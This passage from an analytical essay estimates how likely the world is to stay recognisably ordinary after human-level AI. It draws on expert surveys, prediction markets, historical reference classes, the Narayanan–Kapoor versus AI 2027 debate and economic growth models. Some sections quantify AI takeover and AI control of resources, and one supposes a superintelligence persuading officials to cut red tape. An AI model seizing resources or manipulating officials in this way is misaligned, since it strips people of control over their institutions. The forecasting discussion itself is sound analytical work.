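The probability depends on whether a change as large as electricity still leaves the world ordinary. If it doesn't, only the first row counts, and the experts' figure is 30%. If it does, the figure rises to 65%. Narayanan and Kapoor would say it does, since they regard electricity as a normal technology, but someone comparing daily life in 1880 and 1960 might disagree. This choice more than doubles the result, while replacing the experts with superforecasters changes it by less than five points.

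The question behind the 30% and 65% figures doesn't assume that AGI arrives, so neither figure is an ordinary share yet. The same survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 20% that most panellists will recognise AGI by 2039.

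The experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35%. Worlds with AGI by 2039 could account for only about 20 of those 35 percentage points, even if AI reached one of those levels in all of them. The other 15 or so would have to come from worlds without AGI by then. This calculation is approximate, because it combines medians with averages and because the panel might be slow to agree that AGI had arrived. But it suggests that the experts expect much of the impact to come from weaker AI.

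The LEAP figures alone don't limit the ordinary share after AGI. The 20% of worlds with AGI could all fall within the 35% where AI reaches level 9 or 10, making the share zero, or all fall outside it, making the share 100%. If AGI makes a very large impact more likely, which is hard to doubt, then worlds with AGI are ordinary less often than worlds in general, and the experts' 30% and 65% become maximums for the ordinary share in 2040. These maximums cover only a short period after AGI arrives, since in many of these worlds it would have existed for just a few years.

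The panel had answered the same question in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' most popular choice moved from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 in 2026. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Some individuals changed their forecasts much more than these averages did, with about 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a whole level and 11% lowering theirs by as much. One level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so the views of many participants are far from settled.

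Another answer suggests that the panel may still underestimate how fast AI will improve. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best system would manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the experts also expect AGI too late, their figures for 2040 probably overstate the chance of an ordinary world. They could still be right about what would happen after AGI, because faster progress in software need not mean faster change in society.

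The survey also provides evidence that the size of AI's impact is a separate question from whether that impact is good. Superforecasters expected AI to have a slightly smaller impact than experts did, but a larger share of them expected it to be good for the United States over the next twenty years (69.8%, compared with 57.5% of experts).

### Bets on the five worlds

Two forecasting sites have asked which of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds will come about. Metaculus combines the probabilities that people submit. On Manifold, people trade answers with play money, and each answer's price is read as its probability. Both questions include worlds where AI fizzles out, so we have to exclude those to get closer to the probability that the world stays ordinary after advanced AI.

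Civilisation recognisably continues in Futurama and AI-Dystopia, so the calculation is:

ordinary share = (Futurama + AI-Dystopia) / (100% − AI-Fizzle)

In December 2025, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* gave Futurama 36%, AI-Dystopia 9%, Singularia 38%, Paperclipalypse 7% and AI-Fizzle 10%. If AI-Fizzle is excluded, the two ordinary worlds, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, hold 45 of the remaining 90 percentage points, or 50%. This is close to the minimum of 46% derived earlier from Wildeford's forecast for 2100, although his forecast used a different trigger.

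The Metaculus question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) had 245 forecasters by October 2025. They gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%, leaving 25.5% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. If those two were the least likely answers, each had between 7.2% and 18.3%. With AI-Fizzle excluded, the two ordinary worlds, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, would then have a combined share of between 61% and 69%.

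The Metaculus question is about 2050 and the Manifold question is about 2150. A longer horizon should lower the ordinary share, and Manifold's figure is lower. But different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much the share would fall over the extra century. The two groups also disagree about what a recognisable world would be like. AI-Dystopia accounts for nearly half of the recognisable worlds on Metaculus and only a fifth on Manifold.

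Removing AI-Fizzle still leaves worlds without HLMI, since the AI in Futurama falls short of it. If more capable AI changes the world more, the ordinary share after HLMI should be lower than these figures. Removing AI-Fizzle also causes a smaller error in the other direction, because that category could include worlds where governments keep capable AI out of use. If half of Manifold's 10% came from such worlds, that half should stay in the calculation, and the result would be 50/95, or about 53%. One Manifold user asked whether AI-Fizzle would include a future where a world war ends the attempt to build superintelligence, and that future might not be ordinary.

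Manifold's price is also weak evidence of what bettors believe. Total trading came to 9,931 units of play money, and a single purchase was for 2,000. The market's creator remarked that 2150, and even Metaculus's 2050, was too late for anyone seeking a profit. When one user asked why anybody would bet, another answered that the perceived probability might rise. A trader who bets for that reason is predicting other traders' opinions over the next few years, and can sell long before 2150.

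Manifold's moderators will choose the winning answer in 2150 based on their own opinion at the time. People who grew up in a world that would seem very strange to us may find it recognisable, much as people today find it normal to carry a phone with a camera everywhere. Bettors therefore have to predict the moderators' standards as well as the future.

One trader thought Futurama was heavily overpriced because it was unstable. It would last only if everyone stopped working towards superintelligence, or if superintelligence left the world much as it was. The same trader considered AI-Dystopia the most likely stable outcome for AI of middling ability, since a dictator could use AI to keep a regime in place forever. If the trader is right, a longer horizon should lower the price of Futurama but not necessarily that of AI-Dystopia.

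### Who answers, and how the wording affects them

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader argued that researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. If so, the survey's averages are probably too high for extreme outcomes and too low for neutral ones. Respondents gave a neutral effect 21% on average. If the 85% who didn't answer would have given it 30% on average, the figure for everyone invited would be about 29%.

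AI Impacts checked for one form of nonresponse bias. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as all the researchers it contacted. But 59% of those who did take part gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all participants, so seniority made little difference to this answer. The check can't show whether people who ignored the survey had different opinions from equally senior people who completed it.

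Selection can have a far larger effect when people choose to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about the dangers of AI. Before the event, people answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, about AI causing extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power. Their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. Part of the difference could come from small changes in wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, or the two years of AI progress between the surveys. Even so, a figure from a group that gathers because of its interest in AI risk should carry little weight as evidence of what AI experts think.

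Other kinds of selection are harder to correct. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and these people may be more likely than their colleagues to expect AI to transform the world. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in the December 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts got its names. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

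Differences in wording can also produce inconsistent answers. In 2023, some respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Yet the median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. Adding a 100-year limit to the first question lowered the average only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Respondents may have expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

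Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the graduates saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller.

A survey of the ordinary share could test for this problem by asking half of the respondents for the probability that the world stays ordinary and the other half for the probability that it doesn't. If the two averages added up to much less or much more than 100%, the wording would be influencing the answers.

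Averages also hide disagreement. Sarma and colleagues mention a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. An average ordinary share of 50% could likewise come from people who are all unsure, or from two groups nearly certain of opposite outcomes.

The table brings together the converted figures. Only the AI Impacts figures are conditional on HLMI.

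| Source | Condition | Horizon | What counts as ordinary | Converted figure | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, value of HLMI | HLMI exists | Long run, no date | A neutral effect | None (the 21% measures value) | Five options may encourage answers near 20% |
| AI Impacts, pace of technology | HLMI exists | 2 years; 30 years | No dramatic increase in pace | At most 80%; at most 20% | Low response rate; unclear whether a faster pace would make the world unrecognisable |
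| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | None | 2040 | Impact below electricity's; up to electricity's | 30%; 65% | Experts may expect AI to improve too slowly |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | None | 2040 | Impact below electricity's; up to electricity's | 34.5%; 68.5% | A good record on short-range questions may not carry over to 2040 |
| Metaculus | AI does not fizzle | 2050 | Civilisation recognisably continues | 61–69% | Forecasters choose to take part; weak trigger |
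| Manifold | AI does not fizzle | 2150 | Civilisation recognisably continues | 50% | Little trading; moderators decide by opinion; weak trigger |

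## Starting from past technologies and past upheavals

A forecaster can start from what happened in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, rather than from surveys of what people expect. If one in five of those cases ended in upheaval, the starting probability is 20%, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever makes the new case unusual. In 2023, Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collected such starting probabilities for superhuman AI. It cites a 1993 essay in which Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that this method is much more likely to yield realistic forecasts than reasoning from the details of the case.

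A starting probability can depend more on the choice of reference class than on the history itself. Freitas-Groff cites an estimate that half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans arrived. The same evidence gives different probabilities that a less intelligent species dies out, depending on which species are classed with superhuman AI. The probability is 50% if the class contains only humans, about 6% if it contains all eight great apes, because he knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused, and about 0.1% if it contains all 450 or so primates.

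Critics say that such arguments end in "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing the precedent it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some precedents are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

### Three kinds of precedent

General-purpose technologies such as electricity, computers and the internet are the most familiar precedent. They changed nearly every industry, but over decades, and none brought world growth close to 30% a year. If AI resembles them, the ordinary share should stay high for a long time after the trigger.

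Farming and industry are a less comforting precedent, because each sped up economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson, who calls these periods growth modes, estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The move to industry made growth roughly sixty times faster, and the move to farming sped it up even more. Another jump as large as either of these would make the economy double every three months or less. The earliest figures are rough guesses, because there are no records of output from the Stone Age.

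Growth modes are an awkward reference class because a change only counts as a new mode if growth sped up. Every case in the class is a transformation, so the class cannot show how often a promising breakthrough leads to one. If AI does belong in the class, the past cases can still indicate how large and how fast the change might be, though some ordinary years may come first, as they did in the industrial revolution.

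Many warnings about AI draw on encounters between more and less capable species. Freitas-Groff quotes Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reply that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence may therefore give a species power over others only above some level, or in combination with something else.

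Freitas-Groff also considered using encounters between human groups. One source he found projected that 90% of minority languages would disappear. He left this out because much of the loss comes from people joining a larger society, which is very different from dying out. That is sensible for estimating extinction, but these cases matter for the probability that the world stays ordinary, because people can survive and still lose the world they grew up in, including its language and institutions, to a more powerful neighbour.

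### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff used six reference classes to estimate both the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it ends up controlling. The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years.

| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent or capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
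| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% (chance that the invention transforms the world) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defects in consumer products | 2.3% | – |

His starting probabilities range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for AI control. He gave the most weight to the species class, followed by other extinction threats.

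His method of averaging greatly affects the results. The ordinary weighted average for extinction over fifty years is about 4%, while the geometric average, which multiplies the odds together, is about 0.03%. A single tiny estimate pulls a geometric average down sharply, and some of these classes produce tiny estimates. For AI control, the two methods give 16% and 26%.

The estimates for extinction after a threatening invention also show how little the record can rule out. Freitas-Groff started from a standard neutral assumption, known as the Jeffreys prior, and updated it on past cases. If an event has happened k times in n cases, the resulting estimate for the next case is:

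estimate = (k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

One of his estimates is 5%, or 0.5/10, which corresponds to nine categories of threatening invention and no extinctions. But if the true risk were 40% each time, humanity would still have had about a 1% chance of surviving all nine. Nobody can observe a history in which humanity went extinct, so our survival is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems.

The control figures depend heavily on how fast AI acts, which is also a central question for the ordinary share. Humans took thousands of years to occupy the planet. In the species class, Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to AI moving at that speed, which would mean almost no effect within fifty years. He gave the other half to AI moving as fast as its computations allow, which would bring the whole effect within those fifty years. The 6.0% in the table combines the two cases.

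Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and it contains at least one apparent mistake. The weighted average for AI's share of the economy after fifty years is 30.5%, although all seven estimates behind it are above 50%. The overall range is more useful than any single average.

Neither range gives the probability that the world stays ordinary. Subtracting the extinction figure from 100% would again count utopias and dictatorships as ordinary. In most of the classes, the control figure is an expected share of resources, not a probability. An expected share of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance that AI takes everything, or near certainty that it runs a fifth of the economy. A large share can also be compatible with ordinary life, since Freitas-Groff's own sources put corporations' share of global assets at 54% or 63%. He also points out that AI control could in theory increase humanity's potential.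 He thinks the risk of existential catastrophe lies somewhere between the two ranges.

The record of past inventions in his tables comes closest to giving a probability that the world stays ordinary. He picked out inventions that might have seemed capable of fundamentally altering the world, and counted how many did so on the scale of writing or the industrial revolution. The formula above gives the next such invention a 17.8% chance of transforming the world within fifty years, and an 82.2% chance of not doing so. If we count every historic invention instead, the chance of transformation falls to 1.3%.

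Even the 82% is only a starting point. It depends on Freitas-Groff's judgments about which inventions seemed promising and which had altered the world, and he thought the resulting chance of transformation might be a little too low for superhuman AI. He calculated that the historical record would have less than a 1% chance of occurring if the true rate of transformation were above 53.7%, so the ordinary share could be as low as 46% without contradicting the record. His ten-year estimate of transformation is 19.5%, which is higher than his fifty-year estimate. That would be impossible if both estimates covered the same inventions, but they probably don't, because recent inventions haven't yet existed for fifty years.

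### Weighting two classes

Nobody has to choose a single class. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI is either another major invention or the start of a new growth mode. For inventions, Freitas-Groff's figure gives an ordinary share of 82% after fifty years. For growth modes, suppose it is 10%, to allow for a start as slow as that of the industrial revolution. If w is the probability that AI belongs with the inventions, then:

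ordinary share = w × 82% + (1 − w) × 10%

| Probability that AI belongs with past inventions | Ordinary share after fifty years |
|---|---|
| 80% | 68% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 20% | 24% |

A plain weighted average is correct here because the weights are probabilities of two alternatives, only one of which can be true. Changing the weight by ten percentage points moves the result by about seven points, while lowering the 10% to zero would take only five points off the middle row. The forecaster should therefore spend most of their effort on estimating the weight.

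The weight also depends on the trigger. AI that can do most office work has a lot in common with computers. HLMI, unlike any earlier technology, could do every task, including scientific research and installing more AI. A forecaster might reasonably use a weight of 80% for the weaker trigger and 20% for HLMI.

### The case for treating AI like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed argument for weighting past technologies heavily. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they divide technological change into four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of running a company. Each step has its own speed limits, so sudden progress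 in a laboratory doesn't produce sudden change elsewhere.

Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators had no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified saw little improvement in efficiency. The large gains came only after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Companies had to discover these changes by experiment, industry by industry.

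Change is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A tool sold by Epic to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

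Some knowledge is also slow to acquire. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning had to be safe enough for real roads. Much of the knowledge within a company isn't written down, and new knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies would allow a rapid increase in such experiments, and don't think they should.

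On this view, when machines take over a task, its price tends to fall, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. This would be an enormous change, but they compare it to the industrial revolution, before which most jobs were manual. They also expect market forces to favour well-controlled AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. For example, the cautious Waymo came to lead the self-driving car industry, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise was due to close.

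An accident or attack could still disrupt ordinary life in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, meaning preparation that helps society absorb shocks it didn't foresee. After automated trading apparently contributed to a stock-market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and suppliers can screen orders for materials that could go into a biological weapon. These defences work even if the AI itself misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer them to restricting powerful AI to a few trusted owners, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

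The essay's argument is strong for the years just after a capability appears, but it covers less than the title suggests. It explicitly leaves out military AI, where rivals may deploy systems without waiting for them to become reliable. It describes what Narayanan and Kapoor see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities, so a reader can accept all of it and still think a much faster change quite likely. They also decline to predict what would follow the world they describe. Their evidence can directly inform an ordinary share for the twenty years after the trigger, but not one for a hundred years.

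### Could AI do the adopting?

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the electricity precedent fails because AI can take part in its own adoption. It argues that the most eager users set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. Hospitals bought the old sepsis tools through committees and training sessions, but doctors can open a chatbot themselves. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In its view, AI spreads easily because a person can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without redesigning the office first.

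These figures are impressive, but they measure how many people use AI and are weak evidence of how much it changes their work. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about an earlier survey, which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024 but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of impact too, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Both objections are fair. A few minutes of good advice can change a decision, but most factories and hospitals would need more than advice to change radically.

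The reply rests mainly on the adopters who matter most in the *AI 2027* scenario, which are AI companies, governments and armed forces rather than doctors and lawyers. AI companies are lightly regulated and have much expertise, so they can use a new model for research almost immediately. If this research produces superintelligence, the superintelligence could help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress of self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns, and future AI may learn better. The reply accepts that industry would be harder to change, especially where it needs robots and rebuilt factories.

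Scott Alexander, one of the reply's writers, gives an example of self-adoption in Astral Codex Ten. A company that buys computers also needs technicians, security experts and specialist software. AGI could do all that work and even train the staff, starting the day after the company signs the contract. He still expects a long delay, mainly because of regulation, although he notes that rules held up Waymo's driverless cars for only about five years. The scenario he considers most likely is fairly fast but still includes several ordinary years. AGI arrives in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and output then rises almost vertically.

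*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 response on LessWrong, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of reference class. It argues that they go from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is like past technologies, which doesn't follow. The objection is logically correct, since a new growth mode could also begin gradually. But the four steps and the evidence about high-stakes work give reasons to expect delay whichever reference class AI belongs to.

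In September 2025, a guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explained why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. Two months later, the joint essay in Asterisk showed that the two sides agreed about much of the near future. Both thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with humans doing most jobs. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both also thought AI would matter at least as much as the internet.

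Their disagreement begins after that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, and said that if the transition is long, AI might stop behaving like a normal technology somewhat before those dates. Narayanan and Kapoor have also written that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself recursively.

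### What the record to 2026 can show

AI has since passed tests faster than it has changed the economy. The joint essay said that AI might match or beat expert humans on existing benchmarks, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 suggest that this part of the forecast was, if anything, cautious. Output, employment and firms' use of AI have changed modestly by comparison.

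This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that test scores are a poor guide to usefulness at work, but all three economic measures would lag on the faster view as well. A firm can count as an adopter when a few employees use a chatbot, long before it reorganises anything. Output rises after the reorganisation, as it did with electricity. Employment can hold steady while AI takes over many tasks, provided workers have other tasks to move to, and *AI 2027* predicts that they will until shortly before strong AGI.

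Suppose somebody gives the two views even odds, and thinks modest economic change by late 2026 had a 95% chance if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and an 85% chance if *AI 2027* is right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, then raises the probability of the slower view from 50% to only about 53%. The rise in benchmark scores should raise the probability of the faster view by a similarly small amount, because both sides expected it.

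Evidence from inside the AI companies should distinguish the views better, because the faster view expects change to start there. Second Thoughts mentions a review in which the *AI 2027* writers found that events had moved about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They also estimated that AI had sped up AI research by only 17% of the predicted amount. This shortfall is stronger evidence against their original timetable than slow adoption in hospitals is. However, the estimate covers only one moment in a process they expect to accelerate, and the more recent forecast by Lifland and colleagues still has a superhuman AI researcher likely to arrive in 2027.

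In the comments, one reader objected that stories about firms struggling to use AI should count for far less than the extraordinary growth in AI companies' revenue. Alexander notes that this revenue has grown faster than personal-computer companies' revenue did at the same stage. Revenue is better evidence than a survey of users because it shows that customers find AI worth paying for. But it measures what customers spend, and a firm may spend heavily for years before its output changes, as many factory owners did with electric power.

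Narayanan may have proposed a more direct test. According to a comment under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. It is hard to decide what would count as working. An assistant that books the wrong destination for one traveller in ten is useful to someone who checks its work, but nobody could safely let it book flights unchecked.

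The larger problem is that today's evidence comes from AI that falls short of HLMI. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, and so far AI can't reorganise a whole company on its own either. The two views lead to clearly different predictions only once it can. If firms could hire an AI to do that work and most of them finished reorganising within months, electricity would have been the wrong precedent. It would look like a very good one if such an AI had been on sale for ten years and most firms were still negotiating with regulators, insurers and their own staff.

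## Whether an economy with human-level AI would grow as usual

Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because people had to work out how to use it. If AI could do that work and all other work, history would be a poor guide, so economists have turned to models of growth. In many of these models, growth becomes far faster than any on record. These results are the main reason to expect transformation, rather than an ordinary world, after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

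### Labour that a factory can build

Companies can buy more machines within months, but the number of workers in a country grows slowly. As machines are added faster than workers, each new machine adds less output than the one before, because fewer people are free to run it. In standard models, the size of the population therefore limits output unless technology improves. AI that could do every job would remove this limit. Chips and robots would serve as both machines and workers, so an economy could keep raising output by spending the extra output on more of them.

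Automated research would add a second feedback loop. New ideas let an economy produce more from the same inputs, but they now depend on human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly. If AI systems did the research, higher output would pay for more of them, and their ideas would raise output further.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known versions of this argument. In 2021, Tom Davidson discussed a tenfold rise in growth, to about 30% a year. In 2024, Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Because their estimate already assumes AI this advanced, it implies about a 50% chance that the world stays ordinary through 2100, if growth is the only test.

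The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft, puts AI workers into a textbook formula to see what happens. By AGI he means AI that can do every task any human can do, with robots for the physical ones, which is close to HLMI. He supposes that the United States starts with 100 million AI workers, each equivalent to a person, and that their number doubles every year. The formula is:

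output = technology × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

The exponent on labour is its share of income, about two-thirds, so doubling labour raises output by 59% (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59). Cunningham's draft puts the rise at one-third, which doesn't follow from his formula. The higher output pays for more capital, and before long output itself roughly doubles every year.

Growth would be slower than this in the first years, because the country already has about 167 million people in its labour force. A second 100 million AI workers would raise the total from 267 million to 367 million, or by 37%, and output by about 24%. The following year, output would grow by about 34%, which is above the usual threshold for explosive growth.

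Cunningham answers the objection that adoption would be slow by calculating that even very slow adoption would keep the world ordinary for only about four years. Cunningham assumes that potential output doubles every year while actual output closes 3.5% of the gap each year, a rate at which half of any fixed gap would take twenty years to close. Output then grows by 1.5% in the first year and 6% in the second, but by 28% in the fourth and 46% in the fifth.

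This reply assumes that the economy can keep closing 3.5% of the gap as the gap widens, which means adding more and more output. In the tenth year alone, it would add 24 times its starting output. But construction crews, power stations and planning offices may have a maximum pace, however large the potential gain. If so, slow adoption would hold growth back for much longer than Cunningham calculates.

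He also accepts that regulation would restrict output. But the rules would have to hold output further and further below its potential to keep growth at familiar rates, while the reward for evading them grew. If people insisted on human therapists and teachers, those workers would keep some income, but the supply of everything else would still double every year.

### What happens to wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the long-run state of an economy with human-level AI. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which doesn't.

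Since the number of people is limited, they can't expand bottleneck work forever, so computers eventually take part in all of it. From then on, a worker in such a job is worth the compute that they save. If a computer would need five units of compute to do somebody's job, employing that person is like having five more units. Compute and labour therefore add together, whereas in Cunningham's formula capital and labour multiply. If all work is bottleneck work, the result is:

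output = A × (compute + compute equivalent of all human workers)

Here A is the output from one unit of compute. The first term in the brackets keeps growing and the second doesn't, so output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, and labour's share of income tends to zero. Supplementary work adds some human income, but only up to a fixed limit.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together could manage about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Cunningham starts with 100 million AI workers, a thousand times the higher figure, though his number is for 2030 and Restrepo's comes from a 2023 estimate. If compute doubled every year, a thousandfold difference in the starting point would shift the process by ten years. A shift that long could determine whether the world is still ordinary five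 years after the trigger, but it would matter much less after fifty years.

When AI does research as well, Restrepo's long-run growth rate becomes:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 10% a year, output grows by 15%. This is faster than before, but growth doesn't accelerate without limit, because that would require compute to grow explosively.

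Restrepo assumes the growth of compute rather than explaining it, so his model can't show whether economic growth would be explosive. If an energy shortage held the growth of compute to 3% a year and AI did no research, output would also grow by 3% a year, much as it does today, and labour's share of income would still tend to zero. The economy could therefore grow at an ordinary rate for a century while people earned almost none of its income from work.

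Workers might still be better off than now. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always withdraw to an AI-free zone and produce what they used to. He admits that the proof fails if they need land or other scarce resources, for which they would have to compete with the AI economy. Much supplementary work might also stay human, leaving large parts of the labour market unchanged. Most adults could therefore still have jobs, and the world could pass the work test too, even though output would barely fall if they all stopped working. The model does not include power, so it can't be used to predict whether humans would keep control of institutions that no longer needed their labour.

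### The tasks that AI cannot speed up

Faster growth is much less certain if AI can do most tasks but not all. Suppose an economy consists of many tasks with equal weight, and more of one task is a poor substitute for another, as extra software is for a missing nurse. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when tasks substitute poorly for each other. If the elasticity is 0.5, the production function takes a simple form:

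1 / output = the average, over all tasks, of 1 / amount done

At the start, the amount of every task is 1, so output is 1. If AI makes 90% of the tasks unlimited, their terms fall to zero. The remaining 10% contribute 0.1 × 1/1, or 0.1, so output is 10. However powerful the AI becomes, output can't rise more than tenfold while workers stay in their current tasks. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each gets ten times as many workers. The sum becomes 0.1 × 1/10, or 0.01, and output is 100.

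A tenfold rise over thirty years is average growth of about 8% a year, and a hundredfold rise is about 17%. Whether either world counts as ordinary depends on the test. One test is the table's limit on total output, which equals average growth of about 5.5% a year over the same period.

| Test | Tenfold in 30 years | Hundredfold in 30 years | Hundredfold in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth below 30% a year | Passes (8%) | Passes (17%) | Fails (58%) |
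| Output no more than five times today's | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Most adults work | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Humans in control | Not in the model | Not in the model | Not in the model |

If AI could do nine-tenths of tasks in unlimited quantity and only people could do the rest, wages in a competitive market would rise tenfold or a hundredfold, because the automated tasks would cost almost nothing and nearly all income would go to the people doing the remaining tasks. In Restrepo's economy, computers can also do the last tenth, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

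Steady growth is a generous assumption. If AI took over three percentage points of the tasks every year and workers moved to the remaining tasks each time, annual output growth would start at about 6%, first pass 30% in year 27, and reach about 69% in year 30. Output would still rise a hundredfold by the end, but this path fails a test that applies throughout the period.

The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. The next table shows how much output rises when AI makes 90% of tasks unlimited, with the average yearly growth over thirty years in brackets.

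| Elasticity | Workers stay put | Workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2-fold (2.6%) | 22-fold (11%) |
| 0.5 | 10-fold (8%) | 100-fold (17%) |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold (26%) | 10,000-fold (36%) |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The value of 0.5 has only modest support. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and trace it to a 2019 estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The evidence therefore allows anything from almost normal growth to no ceiling.

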